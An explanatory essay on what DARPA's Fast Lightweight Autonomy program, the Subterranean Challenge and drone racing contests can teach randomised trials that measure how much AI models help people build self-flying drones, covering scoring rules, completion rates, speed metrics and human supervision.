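# What drone autonomy competitions and DARPA programs can teach an assessment of AI uplift in autonomous flight

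## What does an AI uplift assessment need to know about a flying drone?

An AI uplift assessment measures how much an AI model helps people do something, such as write software, carry out a laboratory procedure or build a drone that flies itself. Researchers compare what people achieve with and without the model, and the difference is the uplift. Most such studies so far concern biology, programming and other work done at a desk or lab bench. Autonomous flight has an older tradition of measurement. Since 2015 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, and the organisers of several drone races have set courses for self-flying drones, timed them, counted the crashes and compared the results with those of human pilots. An uplift assessment can borrow from these contests only if it separates how well a drone flies, which the contests measured,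 from how much a model helped the people who built it.

### Uplift as a difference between two groups

Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, define a human uplift study by the shift that access to an AI model produces in human performance, relative to a counterfactual: what the same people would have done without the model. Nobody can observe that counterfactual directly, since a person cannot make the same first attempt twice, once with help and once without. The usual remedy is a randomised controlled trial. Researchers assign people by lot either to a treatment group, which works with the model, or to a control group, which works without it. Chance makes the two groups alike on average in skill, patience and experience, so the gap between their results estimates the effect of the model:

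uplift = average result with the model − average result without it

If 30 of 50 people with the model get a drone through a course, and 20 of 50 people without it do, the uplift is 20 percentage points. Uplift can also be zero or negative, which is why Paskov and colleagues call the word a misnomer.

The word "uplift" also has other uses. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the UK AI Safety Institute has reserved it for help given to bad actors with harmful tasks, while OpenAI has applied it to the improvement from one model version to the next, with no people in the comparison. A drone assessment should use the word for how much AI helps people, because a new model may outscore an old one without making anyone better at building drones.

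Three questions about AI and drones sound alike but require different experiments. The first is how well a finished drone flies, which a race or an obstacle course can measure regardless of who wrote the software or what help they had. The second is how well an AI model flies a drone, or writes its code, with no person involved. Researchers can measure this with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which they score the model's output. The third is how much an AI model helps people build a drone, which requires researchers to compare people who use the model with people who don't.

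A good answer to one of these questions is weak evidence about the others. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer, some with language models and some with only the internet. The novices with models were about four times as accurate as those without. But the models often did better alone than when novices used them, so a benchmark of the models alone would have overstated how well novices could do with them.

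The gap can be wider still when the work is physical. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to attempt five tasks modelled on producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Everyone could use the internet. A randomly chosen 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, while a firewall blocked AI tools for the other 76. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed the three core tasks. The uplift was minus 1.4 percentage points, a difference that chance easily explains.

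With nine finishers in all, the result is weak evidence that the models made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they observed, a trial of that size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36 percent of the time. They learned more by splitting the tasks into 22 steps. At 21 of these, the AI group had a higher success rate than the group without AI. A drone trial in which hardly anyone completes the course would have the same problem, and would also need to measure progress by step.

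The result also depends on the models available at the time. In November 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks. In one of the core tasks, 60 people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, but only 29 went on to use a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 succeeded. Wrong advice from the models explains part of this drop-off, and models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models and took part in the trial, adds that such a study measures the model's capability and people's skill in using it together. Both limits would apply to a drone trial, so its report would have to include the model version and the participants' training along with the result.

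It is also hard to keep AI out of the control group. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, warns that search engines now have AI built in and that control participants can consult a commercial model after hours. Hong and colleagues forbade homework, but four of their 76 controls still admitted to occasional use of AI. Building an autonomy stack takes long enough that control participants would be considerably tempted to do the same. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot study with no AI-free group. Participants had eight hours to speed up a script for training a model, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design measures how much a newer model helps compared with an older one,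 but not how much either helps compared with working without AI.

### How a drone flies itself

The autonomy stack is the software by which a drone senses its surroundings, estimates its own motion, plans a path and controls its motors. Writers divide it differently. *Autonomous Drone Racing* (Hanover, Loquercio and colleagues, 2023) groups sensing and the estimate of the drone's own motion under "perception", followed by planning and control. DARPA lists sensing, perception, planning and control. The division into four is easiest to follow on a simple flight in which a drone starts on a warehouse floor and has to pass through an open doorway to a red barrel in the next room.

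The first step in autonomous flight is sensing. A camera takes about 30 images a second, and an inertial measurement unit, a small package of motion sensors, records acceleration and rotation at a higher rate.

The next part, state estimation, turns these readings into a position, speed and orientation. The software can add up acceleration to get speed, and speed to get position, but small errors grow quickly. If the sensor's acceleration reading is wrong by a constant amount b, the position is wrong by ½bt² after t seconds. An error of 0.05 metres per second squared puts the estimate out by 2.5 centimetres after one second and 2.5 metres after ten, which is wider than the doorway. So the software also tracks fixed points, such as the corners of the door frame, from one image to the next, and uses their apparent motion to correct the estimate. Engineers call this combination visual-inertial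 odometry. According to Hanover and colleagues, it is reliable at modest speeds, but its estimates drift badly where images blur, walls are bare or the light changes sharply, as happens constantly in racing.

Planning then yields a route through the doorway and a timetable for it, that is, where the drone should be at each moment and how fast it should be moving. Control closes the loop. Many times a second the software compares the planned motion with the estimated motion and computes the thrust and rotation that would bring them together, and a low-level controller converts these into commands for each motor. (Some newer systems replace the planner with a neural network that goes straight from sensor data or state estimates to commands.)

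The parts depend on one another, which complicates measuring how much an AI model helps. If the state estimate is half a metre too far to the left, the planner can compute a good path and the controller can follow it exactly, but the drone still hits the door frame. An AI model that helped its users write a much better planner would then add nothing to their completion rate, the share of attempted flights that finish the task. Not everyone writes all four parts, either. Hanover and colleagues point out that good low-level controllers are open-source and free, so a study has to specify which parts its participants build and which they receive.

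Satellite positioning would remove most of the drift, but it works poorly indoors and not at all underground. Flying without it is called GPS-denied flight. Coordinates are also the usual way to tell a drone where to go, so GPS-denied flight needs another way to specify the destination. *Threading the Needle* (Norton and Yanco, 2025) describes how the organisers of a DARPA program had to use distance, compass bearing and a picture of the object at the destination.

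In a laboratory, motion capture can stand in for GPS. Fixed cameras track the drone's position precisely and send it to the software, which spares the builders the hardest part of state estimation. A human pilot in a race has only the video from the drone, so a machine that flies on motion capture has an advantage. *MonoRace* (2026), an account of a race-winning system, says that racing AI should not rely on such outside equipment. Developers can also use tracking data before a flight to tune state estimation and control, though they have no such data in the "uninstrumented arenas" of *On Your Own* (2025). A drone that flies with onboard sensors alone may therefore still have depended heavily on motion capture during development.

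Developers do much of their testing in simulators, where a crash damages nothing. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how software performs there and on a real drone. Hanover and colleagues trace part of it to simplified physics: the common assumptions that thrust grows with the square of rotor speed and that air drag on the body is negligible fail at racing speeds. Another part comes from the propellers, whose vibration disturbs the inertial readings and blurs the images in ways that are extremely hard to model. However, *What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?* (2020) argues that simulation is the only way to make a robot evaluation repeatable. An uplift assessment therefore has to choose between realism and repeatability or test both ways. A simulator could give hundreds of people identical conditions, but the assessment would then measure how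 much AI helps with simulated flight. The biology studies give some reason to worry about the difference, since they found large uplift on computer-based tasks and unclear uplift in laboratory work, though the tasks and participants also differed, so the contrast is only suggestive.

### The programs and seven questions to ask of them

The record of measured drone autonomy begins with DARPA's Fast Lightweight Autonomy program, which from 2015 to 2018 tested small drones in warehouses and woodland without GPS or a link to an operator. According to DARPA's *SubT* page, the Subterranean Challenge began in 2017. Teams of ground and flying robots searched tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves for hidden objects, called artifacts, up to a final in 2021. In the same years, DARPA's OFFSET program tested swarms of air and ground robots in mock city districts. In the 2019 AlphaPilot race, autonomous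 drones had to fly through a series of frames, called gates, in a set order. Swift, the University of Zurich's system, raced human champions in a hangar near the city in June 2022, and its makers published the results in August 2023. In April 2025, the Abu Dhabi Autonomous Racing League (A2RL) and the Drone Champions League held a race with a prize pool of $1 million.

These events differ too much for their headline results to be compared directly. Ortega, Wiest and Hochgeschwender (2026) observe in *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* that many scientific robot competitions specify the scenario, conditions, initial constraints, criteria and methods of observation. Seven questions cover these points for drones and add what else an uplift assessment needs.

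1. What was the task? Reaching a distant point, searching a cave and racing through gates strain different parts of the autonomy stack. A fast racing drone may have no ability to explore.

2. What was the platform? Where organisers issue a common platform, a standard drone for every team, differences in the results mostly reflect software. Where teams bring their own, the results also reflect motors, sensors and budgets. In an uplift trial both groups would need the same drone for the same reason.

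3. What did the teams know in advance? Racing teams usually have a map of the gates, and Hanover and colleagues describe how their software uses it to correct drift. Take the map away and the task is a different one, even on the same course.

4. What counted as success? It may be a completed flight, a time or a number of points. A time exists only for flights that finish, so a fast average can go together with a great many crashes.

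5. What was the human baseline? In drone contests this is the result of a human pilot on the same task, and it shows how hard the course is. It is no substitute for a control group, which shows what builders manage without AI. A drone that beats a champion pilot may come from a team that used no AI model to write its software.

6. How many attempts were there? *What can robotics research learn from computer vision research?* complains that the report "my robot worked" leaves out how often, and under what conditions. The omission is serious, because a drone that completes only 37 percent of its flights will still complete three in a row about one time in twenty. Builders need counting as well as flights: a hundred flights by one team's drone reveal a lot about the drone, and for a comparison of builders they amount to a single case.

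7. What did the organisers and teams publish? Paskov and colleagues found that uplift studies often stay private, or appear without important details of method because of safety concerns. Drone contests can leave gaps of another kind, since a winner's time is news and a list of crashes seldom is. Without the number of failed flights, nobody can work out a completion rate.

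## How did DARPA measure fast flight without GPS?

Fast Lightweight Autonomy (FLA) was a research program with no public contest. DARPA paid three teams to write the software, and until mid-2017 it tested all three on the same courses. Few outsiders saw the flights. The fullest account came out only in April 2025, when Norton and Yanco, roboticists at the University of Massachusetts Lowell working under a DARPA contract, published the test method and the pooled results.

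DARPA wanted a drone that could fly at up to 20 metres per second (72 kilometres an hour), reach a goal up to 1 kilometre away and keep going for 10 minutes. It would have no detailed map, and all its computing had to run on board on 20 watts. A team could complete the longest mission without coming near the speed target, because flying 1 kilometre out and 1 kilometre back in 10 minutes requires an average of only 3.3 metres per second, a running pace.

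The three teams approached the problem differently. The University of Pennsylvania combined cameras with a lidar, a laser that measures distances. Draper, a non-profit engineering company, worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on estimating the drone's state from a camera and inertial sensors. Scientific Systems Company, with the drone maker AeroVironment, used an idea from biology. An obstacle grows larger in the camera image as the drone approaches, and the rate of growth indicates the risk of a collision.

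DARPA gave every team the same drone, which had a commercial frame, commercial motors and an open-source autopilot, and was small enough to fit through doors and windows. DARPA's launch announcement, *Zoom in, Zoom out* (2014), explains that the program was meant to improve perception rather than develop new airframes. The teams added their own sensors, computers and software, within a weight limit that Draper gave as 3 kilograms for the whole aircraft. The drones therefore had the same frames and motors but different sensors. The organisers of an uplift assessment would have to decide whether choosing the sensors is part of the task.

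### What the drones knew before take-off

Norton and Yanco compare a drone that cannot steer by coordinates to a soldier who has a paper map and a compass and looks out for a particular building or vehicle. Before each task, every team received a mission file with the same information. It gave the distance and compass bearing from the start to the goal, and the size and pictures of the object at the goal, either a red vehicle or a red barrel. It also had a satellite image with a line drawn from start to goal, and a height limit. The limit, 4.3 metres in one example, kept the drones from flying over the obstacles.

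A drone needs an accurate estimate of which way it is facing to follow a bearing. If that estimate is wrong by an angle θ and the drone flies straight for a distance d, it misses by about d × sin θ, or 17 metres for a one-degree error over a kilometre. The organisers therefore put printed square patterns on the take-off platform, where a downward-facing camera could read them, and stood another pattern 6 metres away towards magnetic north. The drone lined itself up with these markers, turned to the bearing in the mission file and set off. It had to avoid obstacles, recognise the red object, turn round and fly home.

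The Pennsylvania drone also used the red barrel to correct its goal position, as Mohta, Sun and colleagues (2018) describe in *Experiments in Fast, Autonomous, GPS-Denied Quadrotor Flight*. The software picked out red regions in the camera image, discarded those with the wrong shape, and calculated the barrel's position from its location and apparent size in the image. It then replaced the approximate goal with the measured one. This corrected for both the rough coordinates and any drift that had built up on the way, so a drone with mediocre state estimation could still arrive if it came close enough to see the barrel. A success in FLA is therefore a result for the whole autonomy stack and doesn't show how good any one part was.

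A satellite image was little help for the indoor tests, so the teams instead received a list of possible obstacles, the smallest and largest widths of the openings, and a short description, for instance that there were two aisles and the drone would have to switch from one to the other.

### Judging arrival

The organisers also needed a way to decide whether a drone had reached the goal. They could not rely on the drone's own log, because a drone whose position estimate was 30 metres out would still record a perfect arrival. Norton and Yanco defined a cylinder around the red object, about 12 metres in radius and 5 metres high, and placed three synchronised cameras around it so that all three views covered the cylinder. If the drone appeared in all three pictures at the same moment, it was inside. DARPA's *Smart Quadcopters Find their Way without Human Help or GPS* (2017) describes an official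 at a microphone who called out "Goal, Goal, Goal!" when all three cameras showed the drone.

The method is cheap, works indoors and outdoors, and needs no equipment on the drone. The person watching the pictures does not need to know who wrote the software, so the method would suit an uplift trial in which judges should not know which builders used AI.

The measure is also coarse, because the judges allowed an error of 12 metres. *Fast, Autonomous Flight in GPS-Denied and Cluttered Environments* (Mohta, Liu and colleagues, 2017) reports a laboratory test with motion capture in which the position estimate was less than 0.6 metres out after more than 60 metres of flight, a drift of about 1 percent. At that rate a drone could fly 1.2 kilometres before its error reached 12 metres. The first indoor course was only about 65 metres long, with aisles 3 metres wide. A 12-metre circle would cover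 nearly a fifth of its length and the neighbouring aisle, although the racking would have blocked some of the cameras' view.

A yes-or-no rule also counts a miss of 13 metres and a miss of 100 metres as the same failure. For a later US Army project, Norton, Donoghue and Gavriel (2025), in *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook*, measured in metres how accurately commercial drones return to their starting point on their own. One model, the Skydio X2D, missed by 2 metres with GPS and by 41 metres when it relied on its camera and inertial sensors. Under FLA's rule, the first result would be a success and the second a failure, and reducing the error from 41 metres to 20 would still be a failure. Measuring the distance shows both that improvement and how much accuracy the drone lost without GPS.

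FLA also set a human baseline by having a pilot fly the common platform by remote control on each task. The pilot's drone carried 1.4 kilograms of added weight to match the equipment on the teams' drones, since it would otherwise have been nimbler than theirs. Norton and Yanco say that the organisers collected the pilot's results on every task, but they report neither a completion rate nor a speed. DARPA's announcements and the Pennsylvania team's papers don't report them either, and the results appear to be unpublished.

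This is a serious gap, because the baseline was the only independent check on how hard the courses were. Without the pilot's results, we can't tell whether the failures described below were due to autonomy alone or partly to the woods and the heavily loaded drone, which could have made a human pilot crash too. Even a published baseline would have needed careful interpretation, since a remote pilot depends on a radio link. When the Pennsylvania team lost its monitoring link behind the scaffolding during some warehouse flights, its drone carried on and finished the task, but a human pilot would have been unable to see where the drone was going.

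### Four experiments

Between April 2016 and May 2017, the three teams made 812 attempts in four experiments. Norton and Yanco report the totals for all teams combined.

| Experiment | Course | Reached the goal | Also returned to the start | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, April 2016 | Imitation warehouse inside a hangar | 71 of 120 (59%) | Not required | Averages up to 8.5 m/s |
| 2, November 2016 | Open ground and dense tree lines, with a container or building to avoid | 39 of 136 (29%) | 19 of 136 (14%) | Averages up to 5.5 m/s |
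| 3, January 2017 | More complex terrain, tree canopy, structures to fly around and through | 91 of 253 (36%) | 38 of 253 (15%) | Flight at 20 m/s achieved |
| 4, May 2017 | From outdoors into a warehouse and back | 49 of 303 (16%) | 23 of 303 (8%) | Averages up to 7.5 m/s |

In the warehouse, a drone 0.76 metres across had to pass obstacles through gaps of at least 2.1 metres, which left at least 0.67 metres on either side if it kept to the middle. The easiest task was to fly down an empty aisle. Others required the drone to zigzag between obstacles, or to change aisles because the first was blocked. Mohta and colleagues' 2017 paper shows how much a small change in the course could matter. When the opening between the aisles ran at 45 degrees, their drone could see part of the second aisle before reaching it, and it crossed without trouble. When the drone had to move sideways at 90 degrees,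 it lost sight of every point it had been tracking. It still reached the goal, but its position estimate jumped and its heading drifted because the new points, at the far end of the second aisle, were too distant for it to judge their range.

The same weakness explains many of the difficulties on the longer courses. The smooth warehouse floor gave the cameras almost no nearby detail to track, and the resulting drift made the Pennsylvania drone miss the goal on some flights. Outdoors, the drones had to cross long stretches of featureless ground. Going through a door was harder still, because the cameras had to adapt from sunlight to a dim interior within moments. In one sequence that Mohta and colleagues published in 2018, the exposure time changed from 10 milliseconds indoors to 0.01 milliseconds outside. Their drone's two cameras had to change exposure together because the software compared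 the brightness of the same point in both images.

Navigation also became harder. On the Pennsylvania team's own mixed course, the building's only open door was on the far side, and the drone had to explore until it found it. According to DARPA, drones in Experiment 4 sometimes hovered partway along the course and then flew home, as programmed, when they could not find a next step. One came close to the target in a woodland clearing, took a wrong turn into another clearing and kept going until a safety pilot took over and landed it.

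A longer course also gives a drone more chances to fail. The last task of Experiment 4 led through dense scrub, across open tarmac, through a large door and around a complicated interior. If a drone gets through each of these four stretches 63 percent of the time, and the stretches are independent, it reaches the goal on 0.63⁴, or 16 percent, of its flights, which happens to be the completion rate in Experiment 4. The teams could therefore have been about as reliable on each stretch as they were on a whole warehouse course a year earlier. A single stretch that stopped nearly everyone could also have produced the same rate. We cannot tell which happened, because Norton and Yanco do not break the failures down by place or cause.

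The results separate the outbound leg of each flight from the return, which shows which half of the mission needed work, as the round-trip rate alone could not. Of the flights that reached the goal, 49 percent got back in Experiment 2, 42 percent in Experiment 3 and 47 percent in Experiment 4. The round-trip rate therefore halved in the last experiment because fewer drones reached the goal, while those that did were about as likely as before to return. The flights that reached the goal are a favourable selection, however, with better software, an easier task or better light than the rest.

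Completion rose from 29 to 36 percent between November 2016 and January 2017, even though the terrain became more complex. The teams had two more months to improve their software, but the tasks also changed, so the two effects cannot be separated from these figures. Repeating one unchanged task at every experiment would have helped. An uplift trial that ran for weeks and became harder over time would need such a task for the same reason.

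In Experiment 4, each team had 20 minutes for each task. Between flights, team members changed the algorithms on their laptops, loaded them onto the drone and launched again, using a spare drone after a crash. The attempts were therefore not repeated tests of a finished product. This suited a program meant to improve the software, but it makes the pooled rate harder to interpret. A drone that hits a tree after ten seconds leaves time for several more attempts, while a full round trip uses much of the slot, so the pooled rate probably gives extra weight to software that failed quickly. The 812 flights also provide only three cases for comparing builders.

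### What the speed figures measure

Norton and Yanco calculate the average speed as

average speed = length of the shortest path around the obstacles ÷ flight time

and they calculate it only for flights that reached the goal or, for the round trip, returned to the start. The length is an approximate figure for the course and does not depend on the route that the drone took. This is a sensible choice in one respect, because a drone gains nothing by racing along a detour.

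Suppose the shortest path to the goal is 200 metres and two drones each make ten attempts. Drone A reaches the goal nine times, taking 50 seconds each time, so its average speed over successful flights is 4 metres per second. Drone B crashes nine times and reaches the goal once, in 20 seconds, so its average is 10 metres per second, two and a half times as fast. But if each failed flight lasts 10 seconds, B spends 110 seconds in the air per arrival, while A spends about 51. Someone who needed to get something to the goal would choose A, which would also save the cost of replacing several drones.

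The average also hides variation within a flight. A third drone covers 100 metres of open ground at 20 metres per second and 100 metres of woodland at 4. It takes 30 seconds, so its average is 6.7 metres per second. A fourth flies the same 200-metre course at a constant 10 metres per second but wanders for 300 metres, so its average is also 6.7. The third drone's builders would need help making it faster among trees, while the fourth's would mainly need help with choosing a route.

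Reports of flight speed should therefore include a completion rate. *Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system* (2025) gives both for test flights in boreal forest. In the harder of two forests, with a target speed of only 1 metre per second, the original system completed 6 of 15 flights. It struck small branches 22 times, but only four of those collisions ended a flight, so collisions and failed flights should be counted separately.

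Norton and Yanco report that Experiment 3 achieved the program's goal of autonomous flight at 20 metres per second. They do not present this as an average over a course, and other accounts suggest that it applied to open ground. Draper (2017) reports that its team flew at up to 10 metres per second in cluttered areas and up to 20 in open ones. The Pennsylvania team reached about 18 metres per second on 300-metre straight lines in an empty field, following a preset path. Mohta and colleagues explain that above that speed the motors could no longer maintain the drone's height. The same team's earlier system had reached 7 metres per second in an empty warehouse aisle.

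Braking distance accounts for much of the difference. A drone that has to stop before it hits something it has only just seen needs a clear distance of

v²/2a + vt

where v is its speed, a its braking deceleration and t the delay before it reacts. The Pennsylvania team designed for a deceleration of 10 metres per second squared and sensors that see 20 to 25 metres ahead, and its later planner computed a new path three times a second. At 20 metres per second the drone needs 20 metres to brake and covers almost 7 more during one planning cycle, which is slightly further than it can see. Where a wall or a row of trees leaves only 5 metres in view, the same formula limits it to about 7 metres per second. The speed target was thus within reach wherever the view was long, and improvements that made a drone faster across a field did little for it at a blind corner.

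DARPA's original target, announced in 2014, was speeds up to 20 metres per second "while navigating within complex indoor spaces", which was stricter than the target the teams met. The published results support 20 metres per second in the open and, at best, roughly half that among obstacles. It took until January 2025 for *Safety-assured high-speed navigation for MAVs*, in the journal *Science Robotics*, to report autonomous flights above 20 metres per second that also avoided thin obstacles and passed through narrow spaces.

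A top speed is also easy to misreport. DARPA's *FLA Program Takes Flight* (February 2016) announced that the common platform could reach 20 metres per second with its sensors on board, and that some teams had separately shown their drones avoiding obstacles at slow speed. The technology site New Atlas combined the two results in the headline *DARPA's fully-loaded quadcopter autonomously navigates an indoor maze at 45 mph*. A reader objected in the comments that DARPA's video labelled the fast flight as remote-controlled.

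### Layouts, anonymous teams and the second phase

In Experiment 1 the organisers moved the obstacles and the starting position between attempts to prevent overfitting, in which developers tune software so closely to one course that it fails on any other. For example, a team that knows the second gap is on the left can write a program that simply turns left there, which would fail if the gap moved. According to Mohta and colleagues, a task counted as complete only after three successful flights on different layouts. Such a rule is stricter when fewer attempts are allowed. A drone that succeeds on 59 percent of its flights has about a one in five chance of succeeding three times in three attempts, but about a two in three chance of succeeding at least three times in five.

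The organisers left each outdoor course unchanged because changing light and wind already varied the conditions. This reasoning is only partly convincing. Light and wind test whether the cameras and the controller can cope with disturbance, but the trees and doors stayed in place, so teams could adjust their software after watching it fail at a particular tree. If such adjustments had any effect, they raised the outdoor completion rates, so the drop from the warehouse to the woods may have been larger than the figures show. Leaving a course unchanged is a bigger problem in a trial of AI help, because a language model can write a fixed route for a known course very quickly.

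Varied layouts are still used, at least indoors. *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports ten flights at each combination of speed and difficulty, with a 15-metre obstacle course rearranged before every flight. It also gives a calculated score for how hard each environment was to cross. FLA's published results contain no such score, so readers must rely mainly on descriptions of the terrain to judge how much harder one experiment was than another.

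The results are anonymous as well as pooled, so readers cannot connect a team's methods with its performance. If the three teams shared the 303 flights of Experiment 4 equally, the 49 successes could mean that each team reached the goal on about 16 percent of its flights, or that one team did so on 41 percent and the other two on 4 percent each. DARPA observed that some teams did better indoors and others among trees or in the open, so the differences were probably substantial. An uplift assessment could keep its participants anonymous, but it would need to publish a separate result for each of them to show how much builders differ within each group.

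The teams could be compared directly only in Phase 1. In Phase 2, in 2017 and 2018, DARPA told each team to develop its own strengths. DARPA's *Faster, Lighter, Smarter* (2018) describes the final flights in a mock town in Georgia. The MIT and Draper team used fewer sensors than before, relied as far as possible on a single camera, and had its drone map the streets and label the cars and buildings. The Pennsylvania team built a drone about half the size of its earlier one, which flew through a second-storey window with inches to spare, searched for open rooms along a hallway, went down a staircase and left by a door. Both tasks were harder than flying to a barrel, and the change made sense for a program that wanted new abilities. But the tasks had no common score, and DARPA's account does not give the number of attempts for either.

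## How did the Subterranean Challenge score robots searching underground?

The Subterranean Challenge set every team the same task and scored all teams the same way, unlike the last flights of Fast Lightweight Autonomy. A team earned one point for each artifact its robots identified and located. *Team CERBERUS Wins the DARPA Subterranean Challenge* (Tranzatto, Dharmadhikari and colleagues, 2022) puts the cost of the contest at $82 million.

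DARPA held two competitions side by side. Teams in the Systems competition brought real robots, while teams in the Virtual competition submitted software that ran in simulated worlds. Each competition had preliminary events, called Circuits, for tunnels, urban underground spaces and caves. Each ended with a Final Event in September 2021 that combined all three environments. DARPA cancelled the physical Cave Circuit because of the pandemic.

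### One point within five metres

The Final Event had ten types of artifact. Some were easy to recognise by eye, such as a backpack, a drill or a heated dummy that represented a survivor. Robots found a phone mainly by its Bluetooth signal, and could detect a room full of carbon dioxide only with a gas sensor. Teams knew the types and the total number of artifacts, but not how many of each type.

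A report consisted of a type and three coordinates (x, y, z). Under DARPA's *Competition Rules Final Event* (2021), it earned one point if the type was correct and the position was no more than 5 metres from the true one (x₀, y₀, z₀):

√((x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² + (z − z₀)²) ≤ 5 metres

A near miss scored no points, as with the circle around the goal in Fast Lightweight Autonomy. The team learned the result within about a second and could try again with a better position or a different artifact type, but every attempt counted towards a limit. In the deciding run, each team had 45 reports for 40 artifacts.

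Suppose that late in this run a team has 20 points and has used 38 of its reports. Its next six go as follows.

| Report | Result | Points | Reports left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, 4 m too far east, 4 m too far north and 2 m too high | 6 m out, no point | 20 | 6 |
| The same backpack after another look, 3 m out | One point | 21 | 5 |
| The same backpack again, from a second robot | Duplicate, no point | 21 | 4 |
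| A red bucket, taken for a fire extinguisher | False report, no point | 21 | 3 |
| A blurred object, guessed to be a drill | Wrong type, no point | 21 | 2 |
| The same object, now reported as a helmet | One point | 22 | 1 |

The four wrong reports don't reduce the team's score. But if the robots now find three more artifacts and identify them all clearly, the team can report only one of them. A wrong report loses the team a point only if the team later runs out of reports and still has an artifact to submit.

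This makes the limit stricter for stronger teams. A team that can find all 40 artifacts can submit only five wrong reports if it is to report every one, while a team that can find only ten can submit 35. The weaker team can use its spare reports to guess positions. If a phone lies somewhere in a narrow corridor 27 metres long, three reports spaced 9 metres apart along it can guarantee one within 5 metres of the phone. DARPA warned that it might reject reports from places that a team's robots had not explored, but driving a robot down the corridor would have met that condition. Most participants in an uplift trial would probably be weak by the standards of this contest, so the trial would need a tighter limit or would have to publish the share of correct reports along with the score.

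CERBERUS, the international team that won the Final Event, used all 45 reports in the deciding run and scored with 23 of them. It found 58 percent of the artifacts, and 51 percent of its reports were correct. Poor navigation probably explains few of the 22 reports that failed. When Tranzatto and colleagues compared the paths recorded by the team's four walking robots with DARPA's survey, the average position error ranged from 0.2 to 1.8 metres, well within the 5-metre limit. That margin was more useful for artifacts that no camera had seen. One CERBERUS robot never reached a cube that emitted a Bluetooth signal, but the position it estimated from the signal's strength was close enough to score.

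### A surveyed course that nobody had seen

The 5-metre rule works only if the organisers know where every artifact is and the robots measure from the same starting point as the organisers. DARPA surveyed the artifacts' positions relative to a marker in the ground at the starting gate. A second marker, about 5 metres behind the first, fixed the direction of the coordinate axes. Printed patterns, reflective targets and surveying prisms around the gate gave the robots more points with known positions. DARPA put another pattern and reflective target 15 to 30 metres inside the course.

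The markers inside the course mattered because a small error in direction causes a position error that grows with distance, as it did in Fast Lightweight Autonomy. A robot that misjudges a marker's position by 5 centimetres over 5 metres turns its whole map by about 0.6 degrees and misplaces an artifact 200 metres away by 2 metres. If it makes the same mistake over 25 metres, it misplaces the artifact by 0.4 metres.

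DARPA also tried to keep the layout secret. Between runs, its staff added sections and obstacles, blocked passages and moved artifacts. In the deciding round, the teams ran one after another on the same course, so DARPA isolated the people still waiting, took away their phones and monitored the radio spectrum. CSIRO Data61, a team led by Australia's national science agency, ran last. It did not know that CERBERUS had scored 23 points a few hours earlier, according to DARPA's daily account of the event (2021).

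The course was not completely secret, because the rules did not expressly forbid teams to use what they had learned in earlier runs, although Tranzatto and colleagues report that teams could not reuse maps or data from the preliminary round. The CERBERUS team learned in its first preliminary run that the course began with a narrow tunnel, and concluded that launching drones from the entrance was risky and of little value. DARPA added some surprises for the deciding round, including a hidden mechanism that closed a passage after a robot had gone through. Moving obstacles of this kind blocked two CERBERUS robots, one of them until the end of the run.

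### One person in charge

Once the robots were on the course, only one member of each team, the human supervisor, could communicate with them or see their maps and pictures. Up to four colleagues at the entrance could change batteries, make repairs and modify the software, but they could see only status data such as battery charge. Nobody could use the internet or cloud computing during a run. An uplift assessment could use the same ban so that an AI model could help participants build a drone but not fly it.

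DARPA allowed remote control but expected it to be impractical, because radio signals travel poorly underground. Coordinated Robotics relied on it anyway in the Urban Circuit. Kottege, Williams and colleagues (2023) explain in *Heterogeneous robot teams with unified perception and autonomy* that the team had only four months to prepare. The team's supervisor drove one robot into the course until the video link began to fail, brought it back into range to serve as a radio relay, and then drove the next robot past it.

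Teams could therefore score points with very different mixtures of software and human skill. MARBLE, a University of Colorado team, took third place in the Final Event with four ground robots. *Flexible Supervised Autonomy for Exploration in Subterranean Environments* (Biggie, Rush et al., 2023) reports that the robots worked on their own in the deciding run except for five low-level interventions by the supervisor.

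The CERBERUS supervisor was busier, deciding which area each robot should search, how long it could explore beyond radio range (between 5 and 13 minutes) and which of its finds to report. Twice, a robot found an artifact but labeled it as the wrong type, and the supervisor corrected the label. The supervisor also spotted an artifact in a robot's camera images. So at least 3 of the 23 points depended directly on human eyesight, and losing any one of them would have dropped CERBERUS from first place.

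The supervisor could also be a bottleneck. CERBERUS had set its gas sensors to respond at 1,500 parts per million, half the concentration that DARPA had specified, and one robot sent 30 gas reports within five minutes. The supervisor had to check them while managing the other robots, and the team scored nothing between the 15th and the 33rd minute. It also dropped only three of its eight radio relays, partly because the supervisor was too busy. *Into the Robotic Depths* (2023), by the organisers Chung, Orekhov and Maio, describes supervisors in general as essential to the mission but also as its weak link, according to a summary by Kottege and colleagues.

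In an uplift trial, letting participants supervise their own robots would mix skill at supervising with skill at building software. A participant who builds mediocre software with an AI model's help might still outscore one with excellent software by supervising more calmly. The organisers could avoid this by giving every entry the same trained supervisor, or none.

### A tie at 23 points

Eight teams competed in the physical Final Event, held in the Louisville Mega Cavern, a former limestone mine in Kentucky. Each team had two 30-minute preliminary runs with 20 artifacts, then one 60-minute run with 40 artifacts. Only the 60-minute run decided the prizes. CERBERUS and CSIRO Data61 scored 23 points each, MARBLE 18, Explorer 17, CoSTAR 13 and CTU-CRAS-NORLAB 7, while Coordinated Robotics and Robotika scored 2 each.

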